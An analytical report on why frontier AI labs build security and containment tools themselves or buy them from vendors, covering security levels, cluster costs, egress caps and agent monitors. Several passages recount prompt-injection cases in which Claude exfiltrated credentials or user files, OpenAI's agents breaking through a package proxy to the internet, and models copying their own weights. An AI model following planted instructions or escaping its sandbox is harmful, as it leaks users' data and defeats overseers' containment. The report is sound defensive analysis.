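# Barriers to frontier AI labs adopting outside security and containment products

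## What frontier labs protect, build and buy

Frontier AI labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Like any software company, they have to keep intruders out of their systems. They also have to limit what their own models can do inside those systems, because some models can now find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks without human direction. Specialist firms sell products for both purposes, but the labs write much of this software themselves, partly because of the cost of integration, the need for secrecy and the risk that intruders get in through a supplier.

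Labs do, however, buy from outside companies. In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on a break-in by its own AI agents at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. The report mentions a package server made by the software company JFrog and advice from the security firm CrowdStrike. Several labs have used Irregular, a firm that tests how well models can hack. No lab publishes a full list of its suppliers, so judging how far such purchases reach into a lab's infrastructure requires some inference.

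### Security and containment

Security means keeping outsiders and disloyal insiders away from the lab's secrets. Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, come first because whoever copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The size of the weights helps the defender, because a thief has to move terabytes of data.

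Research secrets offer no such help. A training method may fit in a few lines of code, and a short conversation can give it away. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, points out that such knowledge sits in source code, documents, messages and people's heads at once.

Containment means setting technical limits in advance on what an AI model can reach or change, whatever it tries to do. The usual methods are sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, and egress controls, which limit what data may leave a system and where it may go. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, contrasts containment with supervision, where a person approves each action of an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools). Supervision proved weak in practice because users approved roughly 93% of the permission requests they saw.

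Security and containment overlap. In one internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt with hidden instructions to steal credentials, and in 24 of 25 attempts Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The engineers concluded that only limits on Claude's environment would have stopped the theft. Lisa Thiergart (2025) argued in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, that labs should treat their models as a new type of insider threat, since a model might try to copy its own weights out of the lab.

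But containment can also interfere with security monitoring. Anthropic built its desktop product Cowork around a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one. This isolation contained the agent, but it also prevented endpoint detection, the software that records activity on a computer and raises an alarm when it looks like an attack, from monitoring what happened inside the virtual machine. Corporate customers then asked why their software could not do so.

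### The layers of a lab's infrastructure

Staff devices and accounts form the outermost layer. In May 2025 Anthropic described the protections it had introduced under ASL-3, its own tier of safeguards for more dangerous models. They include endpoint detection, hardware keys for logging in, a rule that only approved programs may run, and hardware only from vetted vendors. Anthropic does not name the suppliers. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) is more specific. OpenAI took its identity system, Entra ID, from Microsoft and built a service called AccessManager to handle permissions. Access to storage that holds model weights requires approval from more than one person and expires after a set period. OpenAI's job advertisement *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform* describes a team that designs and builds such systems.

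Below that lies code. Programmers assemble most software from packages that strangers wrote, and a poisoned package can carry an attacker inside. Anthropic scans these dependencies, verifies packages and requires cryptographic signatures on changes to its most sensitive code. OpenAI placed JFrog's Artifactory between its sandboxes and the internet, self-hosted, meaning on OpenAI's own machines. Artifactory kept copies of packages so that agents could install software without contacting public sites. (In July 2026 agents broke through it and reached the internet.)

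The training cluster is the group of machines on which a lab trains its models, and it holds the unreleased weights. OpenAI built its research clusters on Microsoft's Azure cloud and runs them with Kubernetes, open-source software that distributes programs across many machines. The network blocks all outbound traffic except to listed destinations. Cisco (2026) lists OpenAI as a user of Cilium, open-source networking software for Kubernetes that Cisco also sells in a commercial version, though this is a vendor's claim about its own customer. OpenAI says it protects the weights with "bespoke controls" and deliberately withholds how it detects intruders. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* reports more than 100 controls, many of which follow the practice of other security-conscious organisations. It describes one control, a cap on how fast data may leave, as more specific to weights. Because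 the weights are so large, a low cap slows theft enough to give defenders time to notice it.

Agent sandboxes isolate unchecked code written by a model. OpenAI calls its research version "container-as-a-service" and gives each run its own isolated environment with a command line, Python and, for some tasks, a browser. In 2024 OpenAI used gVisor, an open-source isolation layer, for some of its higher-risk work. Anthropic also uses gVisor for code that Claude runs in its chat service. For Cowork, Anthropic uses Apple's and Microsoft's virtual-machine software and adds its own traffic filter. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* presents commercial sandboxes from Cloudflare, Daytona and Modal to customers, but does not show that Anthropic runs its own research in them.

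The service that runs models for customers has to stay online, so the lab cannot keep the weights offline. Labs filter dangerous requests to the service and watch for abuse. Anthropic pays outside vendors to monitor forums and black markets for jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. It also requires partners that host its models to match its controls, including code review by several people and protection against insiders.

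The last category is test environments, such as evaluation ranges, which are simulated networks where labs test a model's hacking ability. OpenAI turns off its usual filters for cyber evaluations to measure the model's full capability, so containment depends almost entirely on the environment. OpenAI ran one such evaluation, ExploitGym, in its own container service. Outside firms such as Irregular also supply tests.

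| Layer | What it needs | Is outside supply documented? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff devices and identity | Endpoint detection, hardware keys, permissions that expire | Yes. OpenAI names Microsoft; Anthropic lists product types without suppliers |
| Code and packages | Package checks, signed changes, a second reviewer | Yes. OpenAI names JFrog |
| Training cluster | Egress control, joint approval for access to weights, intrusion detection | Partly. Azure and Kubernetes, and Cilium according to Cisco; OpenAI withholds its detection tools |
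| Sandboxes for agents | Isolation from the host machine and the network | Partly. gVisor and virtual-machine software; no commercial sandbox named for research |
| Service for customers | Request filters, abuse monitoring, controls at hosting partners | Yes. Anthropic pays unnamed intelligence vendors |
| Evaluation ranges | Realistic targets with no path to real ones | Yes, for testing; little detail on who builds and isolates the environment |

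### RAND's five security levels

How much protection these layers need depends on the attacker. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies, listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security, each matched to a class of attacker:

- SL1 should stop amateurs, including more experienced hackers who attack at random.
- SL2 should stop most professionals who look for easy targets and put in moderate effort.
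- SL3 should stop criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.
- SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, the sort that the top institutions can carry out more than 100 times a year.
- SL5 should stop most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it, and RAND's advice on outside products gets stricter at higher levels. At SL1, RAND advises labs to rely on existing products, because home-made security is more likely to add weaknesses than to remove them. SL2 adds a review of each supplier's security. At SL3, the code that touches the weights should contain as little external code as possible, and suppliers' security must match the lab's own. By SL5, RAND wants software only from inside the organisation or from "an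 extremely reliable source". It also judges that off-the-shelf products cannot protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

RAND makes external reviews mandatory at SL2 and asks for an elite external team, with access to design and code, at SL3. A lab that moves up the security levels would therefore have fewer suppliers to choose from but give outside testers more access. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* discloses that the company's head, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report, so a seller of testing helped shape that advice.

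RAND confined its study to theft of weights. A lab could score well against RAND's levels and still run an insecure sandbox, provided the flaws did not expose the weights. The experts agreed far less about SL4 and SL5 than about the first two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, and others thought nothing would seriously slow the most capable states. RAND offers the levels as a guide and does not certify anyone against them.

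In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 or getting solidly to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. She co-leads a task force that is working on a standard for SL5. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the task force's host, the Institute for Security and Technology, also says that current best practice at the labs falls short of SL5. If her estimate was right, labs were then moving from the levels where RAND recommends ordinary products to the levels where it starts to restrict them.

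### The steps of a security purchase

Anthropic's standard for its less dangerous models requires regular review of vendors' security. The labs publish little about how they conduct these reviews, but large companies tend to follow the same sequence of steps when they buy security software.

The buyer first uses a questionnaire to ask the vendor where it stores data, which employees can see that data, how quickly it fixes flaws and which subcontractors it uses. The buyer then asks for an independent report on the vendor's controls, most often a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm assesses the controls against published criteria. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period of months. Neither type tests the product, so a vendor with a clean SOC 2 report can still sell software with a serious undiscovered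 flaw.

The buyer then tries the product on a small part of its systems to see what it catches, how many false alarms it raises and how much it slows other work. This is awkward for a tool meant to guard a training cluster, because a realistic trial needs something close to the real cluster. To integrate the product after the trial, engineers connect it to the company's accounts, logs and alarm procedures and give it the privileges it needs, which are often very broad for security software. At renewal, typically each year, the buyer asks for a new report, reviews any incidents and decides whether the product is still worth its price and upkeep.

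Labs go through these steps as vendors too, because their own customers demand the same papers. Anthropic, for example, holds a SOC 2 Type 2 report. The *Issue Brief* on foundational practices from the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, recommends drawing on SOC 2 and similar frameworks but adds that conventional measures must be supplemented with tailored ones. OpenAI went further in 2024, calling the protection of weights "a bespoke security problem" for which existing compliance schemes would need some customisation. A vendor with perfect paperwork may therefore still have to answer the lab's main question, which is whether its product meets the security needs particular to frontier AI.

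### Are the barriers highest at the cluster and the sandbox?

Labs seem to rely more on their own engineering nearer the weights and the agents, though the evidence is limited. At the outer layers, they mention whole products and services, such as an identity system, endpoint detection and threat intelligence. Nearer the weights and the agents, they mostly mention components, such as Kubernetes or gVisor, which their own engineers configure and surround with their own controls.

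OpenAI's response to the July 2026 incident fits the pattern. Its technical report describes a new architecture with virtual-machine sandboxes, two independent layers of network isolation and automated attack tests that use OpenAI's own models. The report names no outside product for any of these. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from meeting the new requirements, and in mid-August a significant number of workloads for OpenAI's Astra model still had to be moved to the new architecture. These delays gave OpenAI a strong reason to buy any product that would have saved time.

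A lab may have bought a product without disclosing it. Naming a detection product shows attackers what to study, and supplier contracts often forbid publicity, although vendors like to advertise famous customers. Published documents can therefore confirm a purchase but can hardly rule one out. They also contain little about why a lab lacks a product. The lab may have tried one and rejected it, or nobody may sell one that works at the scale of a training cluster, and these are very different obstacles for a would-be supplier. Most of the detail comes from two companies, and OpenAI's fullest description of its cluster dates from June 2024, two years before it began the rebuild.

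## The case for building security tools inside the lab

Security companies design most of their products for office networks, where thousands of people read email, open documents and log in to business software. A training cluster has far fewer users and may spend weeks on a single job. Adapting an office product to a cluster can cost more than the licence. Some of the most useful controls also depend on details of the lab's own models. More recently, some security engineers have argued that AI coding agents make in-house tools much cheaper to write.

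### How a training cluster differs from an office network

An office firewall can inspect traffic between the company and the internet, where most of the traffic worth inspecting passes, and block what looks suspicious. In a training cluster, most of the traffic stays inside. Tens of thousands of accelerators, the specialised chips that perform the training calculations, each work on part of the problem and constantly exchange results. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this traffic as short bursts over networks that use remote direct memory access, which lets one machine write straight into another's memory without involving the operating system. This makes the exchange fast, but endpoint detection works mostly in the operating system and would miss much of what the machines send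 each other.

In *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compared common security standards with the needs of a data centre where one company trains frontier models. It found that the standards assume inspection points that do not exist in the links between accelerators. It also warned that corporate IT monitoring methods "may be infeasible" at a cluster's data rates.

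Clusters also routinely behave in ways that would look alarming on an office network. According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, and one failed machine can halt a run that has lasted for weeks. The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, therefore has to keep moving work away from faulty parts. Labs also save frequent checkpoints, copies of the half-trained model from which a run can restart. A tool that treats sudden restarts and huge file transfers as signs of an attack would raise constant false alarms. But it can't ignore the transfers because, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out, a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model.

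The software changes quickly too. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that its research workloads were diverse and "rapidly evolving", and that an automated system checked the expected configuration whenever the infrastructure changed, usually several times a day. A supplier would have to test each release of its product against a system that might change again later the same day. The hardware also varies. Guo and Tomlinson list accelerators from several companies, each with its own drivers and built-in software, and note that model developers increasingly design their own chips. A supplier may be unable to buy these chips to test its product on them.

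All this shows that office products do not fit a cluster unmodified, but not that only the lab can write suitable ones. The Foundation for American Innovation itself regards labs' improvised controls as a problem, since nobody has a consistent way to assess them, and recommends adapting existing standards. Operators of scientific supercomputers did this when they faced similar difficulties. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) adapted 60 controls from NIST's general catalogue for machines on which high performance is "a fundamental requirement". Commercial vendors have been slower to adapt. Guo told a supercomputing conference in 2022 that many were reluctant to make security changes that slowed their systems, according to Dark Reading's *Security Is a Second-Class Citizen in High-Performance Computing*.

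### What an outside product costs to integrate

Small slowdowns matter. Suppose, for example, that a lab rents 100,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each for a 90-day training run.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One day of the cluster | 100,000 × $2 × 24 hours | $4.8 million |
| The whole run | $4.8 million × 90 days | $432 million |
| A security product that adds 3% to the bill | 3% of $432 million | About $13 million |
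| A fault in the product that stops the run for a day | One day of the cluster | $4.8 million |

The lab would pay the $13 million on top of any licence fee. A background program can cause a 3% overhead because accelerators have to wait for one another. In an office, a background scan would briefly delay one person, but in a training cluster it can delay every server. Suppose the cluster has 12,500 servers with eight accelerators each, and a scan briefly delays each server on one training step in 10,000. On any given step, there is about a 71% chance that at least one server is late and the rest of the cluster has to wait for it.

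An in-house tool would also slow the run, so building one saves only the difference in overhead. If the lab's engineers got the overhead down to 1%, perhaps by running scans only when the accelerators are idle, they would save about $8.6 million per run, or $35 million over a year of continuous use. At an assumed $1 million a year per engineer, that would pay for a team of 35. With 5,000 accelerators instead of 100,000, the savings would pay for fewer than two engineers. The integration-cost argument therefore applies to a handful of very large buyers, including frontier labs.

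In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its new system for monitoring agents uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors (the computing power used to run models). This figure is not directly comparable to the assumed 3%, because it leaves out the rest of the training bill and because the system looks for misbehaviour by models, not for ordinary intruders. But it shows that controls built inside a lab can have a large overhead, and that a lab will accept this for a control it considers necessary. A supplier whose product has a 3% overhead may therefore have less trouble with the overhead than with proving that the product is worth it.

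The cost of interruptions is harder to estimate. Many endpoint products can automatically cut a suspicious computer off from the network. That is sensible for a laptop, but in a cluster it could halt a training run. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an attack. A lab would want its own staff to decide when a tool may disconnect a machine.

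But the same arithmetic can favour buying. A product that prevents a three-day shutdown saves $14.4 million, more than its overhead in the example. OpenAI had a shutdown after the Hugging Face break-in. In its research clusters, it paused every frontier-model run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked the workloads one by one to decide which could resume.

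### Controls that depend on inside knowledge

Anthropic's cap on outbound data is the best-documented example of a control that a supplier could not set up alone. If a model's weights take up 1 terabyte and the cap allows 1 megabyte a second to leave the secure environment, a thief would need about 11.6 days to copy the weights out. Over an uncapped link of 10 gigabits a second, the same copy would take about 13 minutes.

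The delay is useful only if somebody notices the theft in time, and a thief can shorten the delay by compressing the weights. Compressing them to a quarter of their size would cut the 11.6 days to 2.9. A looser cap of 10 megabytes a second would leave defenders only 28 hours, even without compression. The cap also has to apply to the combined traffic on all routes out of the environment, since a thief could otherwise split the weights across many connections.

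To set a cap on outbound data, engineers have to know how large the weights are, where copies of them sit and which systems have a legitimate reason to send data out. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic called this work a "forcing function" because it made the company work out how data was leaving its internal systems, which also helped it detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic described the cap as preliminary and experimental. It expected the limits to become low enough over time to make an undetected theft very difficult, which implies that they were not yet that low. It added that it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection, and that the cap was a step in that direction.

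A tight cap on outgoing data can also rule out some outside products. Many endpoint detection products continuously send records to the supplier's cloud for analysis. If the 12,500 servers in the earlier example shared an allowance of 1 megabyte a second, each could send 80 bytes a second, about one short line of text. The lab would have to make an exception for the supplier, which weakens the cap, or find a product that analyzes the records inside the cluster.

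Even here, inside knowledge matters more for choosing the settings than for building the equipment. Network equipment has long been able to limit data rates, and Guo and Tomlinson mention rate limits on gateways as an option for high-security AI data centres. A lab could buy the gateway and work out the limits itself.

Labs have a stronger case for building a security tool themselves when it has to inspect a model's internal activity. In the first stage of OpenAI's monitoring system, detectors inspect this activity at every token the model produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff who cannot rule out a serious breach within another 30 should pause the activity. To build the detectors, an outside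 supplier would need access to the internal activity of an unreleased model, and it would probably have to adjust them for each new model. Few labs would want to give that access, if only because of secrecy.

Securing Cowork, Anthropic's desktop product, required a different kind of inside knowledge. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's key to Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The traffic filter allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own servers, which Cowork must contact to work. Anthropic fixed the flaw with a new filter inside the virtual machine that passes only requests carrying that machine's own temporary credential. The filter had to be there because requests from Cowork look the same to the servers as requests from any other customer.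 A general-purpose firewall would have had the same difficulty, although Anthropic had also built the filter that failed.

### What OpenAI built on top of bought services in 2024

OpenAI's June 2024 account of its research infrastructure, before the rebuild, shows how a lab can combine outside products with its own tools. OpenAI used an identity system from Microsoft that also flagged unusual logins, and ran its own detection tools alongside it. It wrote Kubernetes policies that limited what each program could do on the cluster, and used private network links where it could so that fewer connections crossed the internet.

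The main part OpenAI wrote itself was AccessManager, a service that sends each access request to the approvers named in its policies. OpenAI could set stricter rules for model weights than for less sensitive resources. It also connected GPT-4 to the service. When a researcher searched for a resource, the model suggested a narrow role that granted access to it, so that fewer people ended up with broad permissions they did not need. Staff checked the suggestions because the model could pick the wrong role.

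OpenAI chose this arrangement partly to accommodate research. It wrote that researchers sometimes needed changes that the normal rules would block, and that in some cases it was "vital" to grant exceptions and add other protections to compensate. An in-house team can judge such a request the same day, with full knowledge of the experiment. A supplier can build a product that allows exceptions, but its staff cannot easily decide which ones are safe.

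OpenAI's account does not show that it had to build AccessManager. Commercial access products also offer approval by several people and permissions that expire, and OpenAI does not explain what they lacked. A security consultancy also tried to break into the research environment, so OpenAI did not rely only on its own judgement. OpenAI's later statement *Security on the path to AGI* describes close work with partners on physically protecting new sites, while the company continued to recruit engineers for its own security programme.

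### When isolation blocks outside monitoring

Cowork's corporate customers could tell from endpoint detection that the virtual machine was running, but not which programs Claude started or which files it opened inside. Anthropic responded by letting administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which can help them investigate a theft but not stop it. The company acknowledged that this "is not the same as live monitoring".

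Other ways around the problem have drawbacks. The customer could install the detection software inside the virtual machine, but an agent that gained control of the machine might switch it off. The developer could open a live channel from inside the machine to the outside, but an agent or attacker might misuse it. A lab that designs both the sandbox and the monitor can plan a narrow channel from the start and decide exactly what may pass through it, whereas an outside supplier usually arrives after the sandbox has been built.

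Anthropic's finding concerns customers' desktop computers, and nobody has published a similar test from a training cluster. But the same obstacle would probably arise there, because OpenAI's new research architecture also uses virtual-machine sandboxes. An endpoint detection supplier would have to ask OpenAI for access to the sandboxes, and OpenAI would have to decide whether the extra visibility justified weaker isolation.

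The episode also counts against building in-house, to some extent. Anthropic designed the isolation itself and had to find a partial remedy when corporate customers asked about endpoint detection. It now advises other developers to plan for this conversation early. If a detection supplier had helped with the design, the two companies might have agreed on a live feed before launch.

### Do AI coding agents make building cheaper?

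Even a lab with good reasons to build its own security tools has a limited number of engineers. Frank Wang, a security practitioner who writes the newsletter Frankly Speaking, argues in *The changing buy vs. build calculus for security* that coding agents have largely removed this constraint. Security teams used to buy tools, he says, because they could not spare the programmers to write them. He claims that AI now multiplies an engineer's output by five to ten, so a commercial product has to offer much more than an engineer could build with Claude or OpenAI's Codex. He gives no measurements to support that figure.

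Wang expects companies to keep buying products that run without a dedicated administrator, or that supply a specialist skill that a company has no reason to employ full-time. In Frankly Speaking's *Why security companies should try hard to get an AI-native customer*, he writes that many AI companies buy CrowdStrike's software for their computers and Material Security's for their email. Operating systems and mail need much the same protection whether a person or a model is using them. The same companies build a tool themselves when it needs deep customisation and has to change quickly. This would explain why labs mention buying products for staff devices and building their own controls for clusters and sandboxes.

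Frontier labs may gain more from coding agents than other companies, since they can use their own models before anyone else. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude helped review routine code changes, which let the company add stricter checks without slowing its programmers much. The company also had 5.2% of its staff in security and related roles, so it had people to direct and check such work. OpenAI now expects models to "soon drive most security work".

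A company founder who is a friend of Wang's makes the opposing case in *There's only one kind of tool security teams should be building*, a post in the newsletter Venture in Security. Varonis, a data-security vendor, sponsored that issue. The founder accepts that AI makes code cheaper to write but argues that writing is the smaller part of the cost, because somebody still has to repair the tool when other software changes, answer alarms at night, train new staff and prepare for audits.

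Suppose a tool takes 20 engineer-years to write and 5 more each year to maintain, for a total of 45 over five years. If agents make the writing five times faster but leave maintenance unchanged, the total falls to 29, a saving of just over a third. If they also make maintenance five times faster, it falls to 9. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much agents will reduce maintenance, and neither writer has data on that. The founder expects AI to take over a growing share of maintenance tasks but thinks large companies will still need people for them.

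Another objection is that a company such as CrowdStrike sees attacks on many customers and can use what it learns from one to protect the others, whereas an internal tool collects data only from the lab's own network. A lab cannot get that wider data by writing software faster. The objection is serious for staff devices, where labs face many of the same attackers as everyone else. It is weaker for a detector that reads the internal activity of an unreleased model, because no supplier has observed that model at other companies.

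Another argument for buying is that the customer has a contract and a supplier to call if the product fails, whereas a company that builds its own tool bears the whole responsibility. The founder adds that auditors may ask for documents, tests and independent checks before they accept an internal tool, and that insurers may raise difficulties after a breach. But a contract would be limited comfort to a frontier lab, since even a large damages payment would not bring back stolen weights.

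The founder makes an exception for companies with strong engineering cultures, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He guesses that the share of companies able to build security products might rise from 1–2% to 4–7%, but admits he made up the numbers. He and Wang therefore agree that frontier labs will build a lot in-house. They disagree mainly about other companies, which matters to suppliers because a product made for one lab's cluster may have very few other buyers.

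Coding agents help suppliers as well. A supplier that can adapt its product to a lab's scheduler in a week instead of six months removes part of the lab's reason to build its own. Code that agents write quickly still needs checking, and Wang himself keeps human review for the most critical parts. In a cluster that costs $4.8 million a day, that review may take up much of the time the agents save.

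## The case for buying from outside specialists

The founders and funders of AI safety companies make most of the public argument for buying. They say a specialist can spread the cost of a tool over many customers, learn from attacks on all of them, and turn research into products a lab can buy. Anthropic's engineers offer evidence from their own products, where widely tested components held while code they had written themselves failed. That is a good reason to use mature software, but many companies that sell AI safety tools are young.

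### The argument for safety companies

Apollo Research tests frontier models for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Its head, Marius Hobbhahn, published *The case for AGI safety products* alongside the announcement. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean systems that could automate AI safety research, including projects that would take an expert six months or longer. An AGI safety product makes such systems meaningfully safer and earns a profit.

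His argument assumes that work on today's agents will help with far more capable ones. He expects this because he thinks AGI will be a scaled-up version of current models. He also thinks some everyday problems resemble the most dangerous ones. Better access controls, for example, stop disloyal employees and would also restrict a model that had turned against its developer. A well-calibrated monitor can be adapted from one kind of failure to another. A supplier could therefore improve its methods on common problems at many companies, where feedback comes quickly, and then apply them to rare failures at a lab.

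Hobbhahn doubts that labs will do all the necessary safety research themselves while they race one another, and he thinks independent companies have "purer incentives". He estimates that an organisation could usefully spend $10–100 million on computing power for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027, and he guesses that venture capital would supply this money faster than philanthropy.

Writing for BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people for AI safety work, Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes make a related case for selling safeguards as products. A researcher with a new technique has to convince executives that a risk is real and then hope somebody implements the technique, whereas a company can offer its product as "a budget decision", which large organisations know how to make. The company also learns from sales whether anyone wants its work, while researchers on grants can spend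 years on the wrong problem. Governments can also require a safeguard once companies can buy it.

Mawby and Landes compare AI safety to fraud prevention in card payments. A bank releases the money in every fraud, but checking only at banks would be foolish because a payment also passes through several other companies. Requests to an AI model also pass through several services, and most AI deployment happens outside the labs. This part of their argument supports safety companies in general more than it supports sales to labs. For developers of frontier models, they suggest tools for understanding how a model works internally, evaluation infrastructure, and software for proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, but not sandboxes or egress controls.

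In *Can startups be impactful in AI safety?*, Kran and Vaidheeswaran (2024) set stricter conditions. They want startups whose profits depend entirely on improving safety, whose founders have deep technical knowledge, and which do not compete with the labs. They tested the idea in a weekend competition that drew 101 sign-ups and 11 finished entries. One entrant proposed a service to train and supervise robots. Kran replied that if he ran a robotics company, he would consider that skill one of its key assets, so an outsider would have to show a significant improvement in performance. Frontier labs could apply the same reasoning to containing their own models.

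Most of these writers have a financial or professional interest in safety startups. Hobbhahn's company sells a monitoring product, Mawby is building a safety company, and Kran co-founded Seldon Lab, which runs an accelerator for AI security startups. BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week* offers founders up to $200,000 in grants, but says that a nonprofit is often the best form and that business incentives match safety only "in rare cases". BlueDot Impact's event announcement *Inside Seldon Lab* predicted that AGI security would become the second-largest industry in history, while the startup Andon Labs calls today's AI safety market "very small". Hobbhahn thinks monitoring is the most promising field but says nobody has yet verified this in practice.

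### How far suppliers can share costs and experience

The cost argument works only if the supplier can sell much the same product to many customers. Suppose a monitor costs $10 million a year to develop, and each lab spends another $3 million a year fitting it to its own systems. If the supplier charges only its costs, a lab would pay the following:

| Customers | Share of development | Fitting the product | Total per lab |
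|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $3 million | $13 million |
| 5 | $2 million | $3 million | $5 million |
| 50 | $0.2 million | $3 million | $3.2 million |

If the lab could build a narrower tool for $6 million a year, buying would be cheaper once the supplier had four customers. Going from 5 customers to 50 would save the lab another $1.8 million. But if fitting the product cost more than $6 million a year, buying would cost more than building, no matter how many customers shared the development cost. A supplier to frontier labs therefore has more to gain from making its product easy to adapt than from finding its fiftieth customer.

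There are also few labs to sell to. In *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, Eric Ho wrote in late 2023 that labs seemed to want three outside services: red-teaming (deliberate attacks to find weaknesses), evaluations and data labelling. He thought this market was small, though each customer might pay a lot. Ho now runs Goodfire, which builds tools for studying what happens inside models. A lab can buy most of the services he listed without installing a supplier's software in its training cluster.

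The argument for buying outside experience is strongest when the seller has already seen many attacks. Gray Swan, a red-teaming company, offers a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions to redirect an AI agent. Anthropic used it to test Claude Opus 4.7 and reported that about 0.1% of single attacks succeeded. The rate rose to 5–6% when attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt between them. A lab could write such a test itself, but an outside benchmark lets customers compare models from different labs.

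A new supplier has less experience. Apollo sells Watcher, a monitor that can block dangerous actions by coding agents. In *Apollo's product vision* (2026), Apollo was still asking organisations with large records of agent activity to become partners. It has since studied tens of thousands of real coding sessions, according to *Watcher is now self-serve*. A frontier lab whose staff and customers use its agents every day probably has many more. Watcher works with agents from competing labs, so Apollo could still see a wider variety of failures, but only if enough customers let it learn from their records.

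### Anthropic's three containment designs

Anthropic's engineers described three designs in their May 2026 post on containing Claude. In one, the chat service runs Claude's code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The container's files last only one session, and Claude has no access to the user's computer. Attackers had been testing gVisor for years, so the engineers spent their review time on the newer parts Anthropic had built around it.

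Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, runs on the user's own machine and needs access to files and commands. At first it asked permission before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Within weeks, users were paying less attention to these requests. Anthropic then added a sandbox based on Seatbelt, which comes with Apple's macOS, and bubblewrap, an open-source tool for Linux. Inside the sandbox, Claude can read files and change those in the project folder, but it has no network access by default. The sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. Anthropic published its code so that others could inspect it.

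Cowork is for office workers, who often cannot judge whether a technical command is safe, so Anthropic put it in a virtual machine with stricter fixed limits. Claude can reach only the folders the user has shared, and the user's login credentials stay outside the virtual machine. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside it, and any failure at startup made Cowork unusable. Anthropic later moved the program that directs the agent outside and kept only code execution inside, so Claude could still help the user when the virtual machine crashed.

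The flaws the engineers described were in Anthropic's own work. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in the code that Claude Code ran before users had agreed to trust a project. Anthropic had also built the traffic filter that let a user's data out of Cowork, while the virtual machine worked as designed. The engineers concluded that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself" and advised other developers to be wary of custom components.

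### Does this favour young suppliers?

None of the components that held came from an AI safety startup. gVisor and bubblewrap are free, and the virtual-machine software comes with the operating system. The engineers trust these components because they have survived years of attacks. A startup's new traffic filter would lack that history, as would a lab's own, so the lab would have no reason to expect fewer flaws in the startup's. The engineers' experience is a reason to use a tested component where one exists, but it offers little guidance on who should write one where none does.

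The comparison is also uneven. The standard components did well-understood jobs, such as keeping one program out of another's memory and files. Anthropic's own code handled problems new to AI agents, where mistakes are more likely whoever writes the code. Somebody had to write it, and Anthropic repaired its filter by writing another one. The post covers only three products, all for customers, so it is weak evidence about research clusters. Established commercial software can also fail, as JFrog's package server did at OpenAI.

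The post supports outside testing more strongly than outside products. People outside the company, who did not share the designers' assumptions, reported the filter's flaw and the three flaws in Claude Code. A lab can get that benefit while still writing its own tools, by paying for outside tests or rewarding people who report flaws.

Anthropic also recommends setting hard limits on the agent's environment before relying on models to judge its behaviour. Watcher uses a model to judge behaviour, and such a model will sometimes miss a dangerous action, so Watcher could work inside a lab's sandbox but could not replace it. A lab that followed Anthropic's advice would look first for better isolation, and the most trusted isolation components are already free.

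### Would a general product fit a lab?

In Apollo's monitor, described in *Announcing Watcher Live*, fixed rules immediately approve or block 55% of an agent's actions. A cheap model checks the rest and passes about 6% of all actions to a stronger model, which decides whether to block them. Customers can set their own rules and thresholds, and larger customers can use models they host themselves. This flexibility is the best reply to the objection that a general product cannot fit a lab, because Apollo does not have to know every lab's rules in advance.

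In Apollo's tests, Watcher caught 93% of the most serious failures and blocked none of the harmless actions. Apollo inserted those failures into real records, including some from its own staff, so a lab's agents might fail in ways the tests do not cover. Watcher added 3–5% to the cost of running an agent and 6–8% to the time it took. OpenAI's internal monitoring has a much larger overhead, but it also inspects what happens inside the model.

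Scale could still be a problem. Apollo reports that Watcher blocks fewer than one in 1,000 actions in daily use. If a lab's agents took 10 million actions a day, that could mean up to 10,000 blocked actions. Staff could not review them all, so the lab would have to write rules for handling them, which is some of the work it hoped to avoid by buying.

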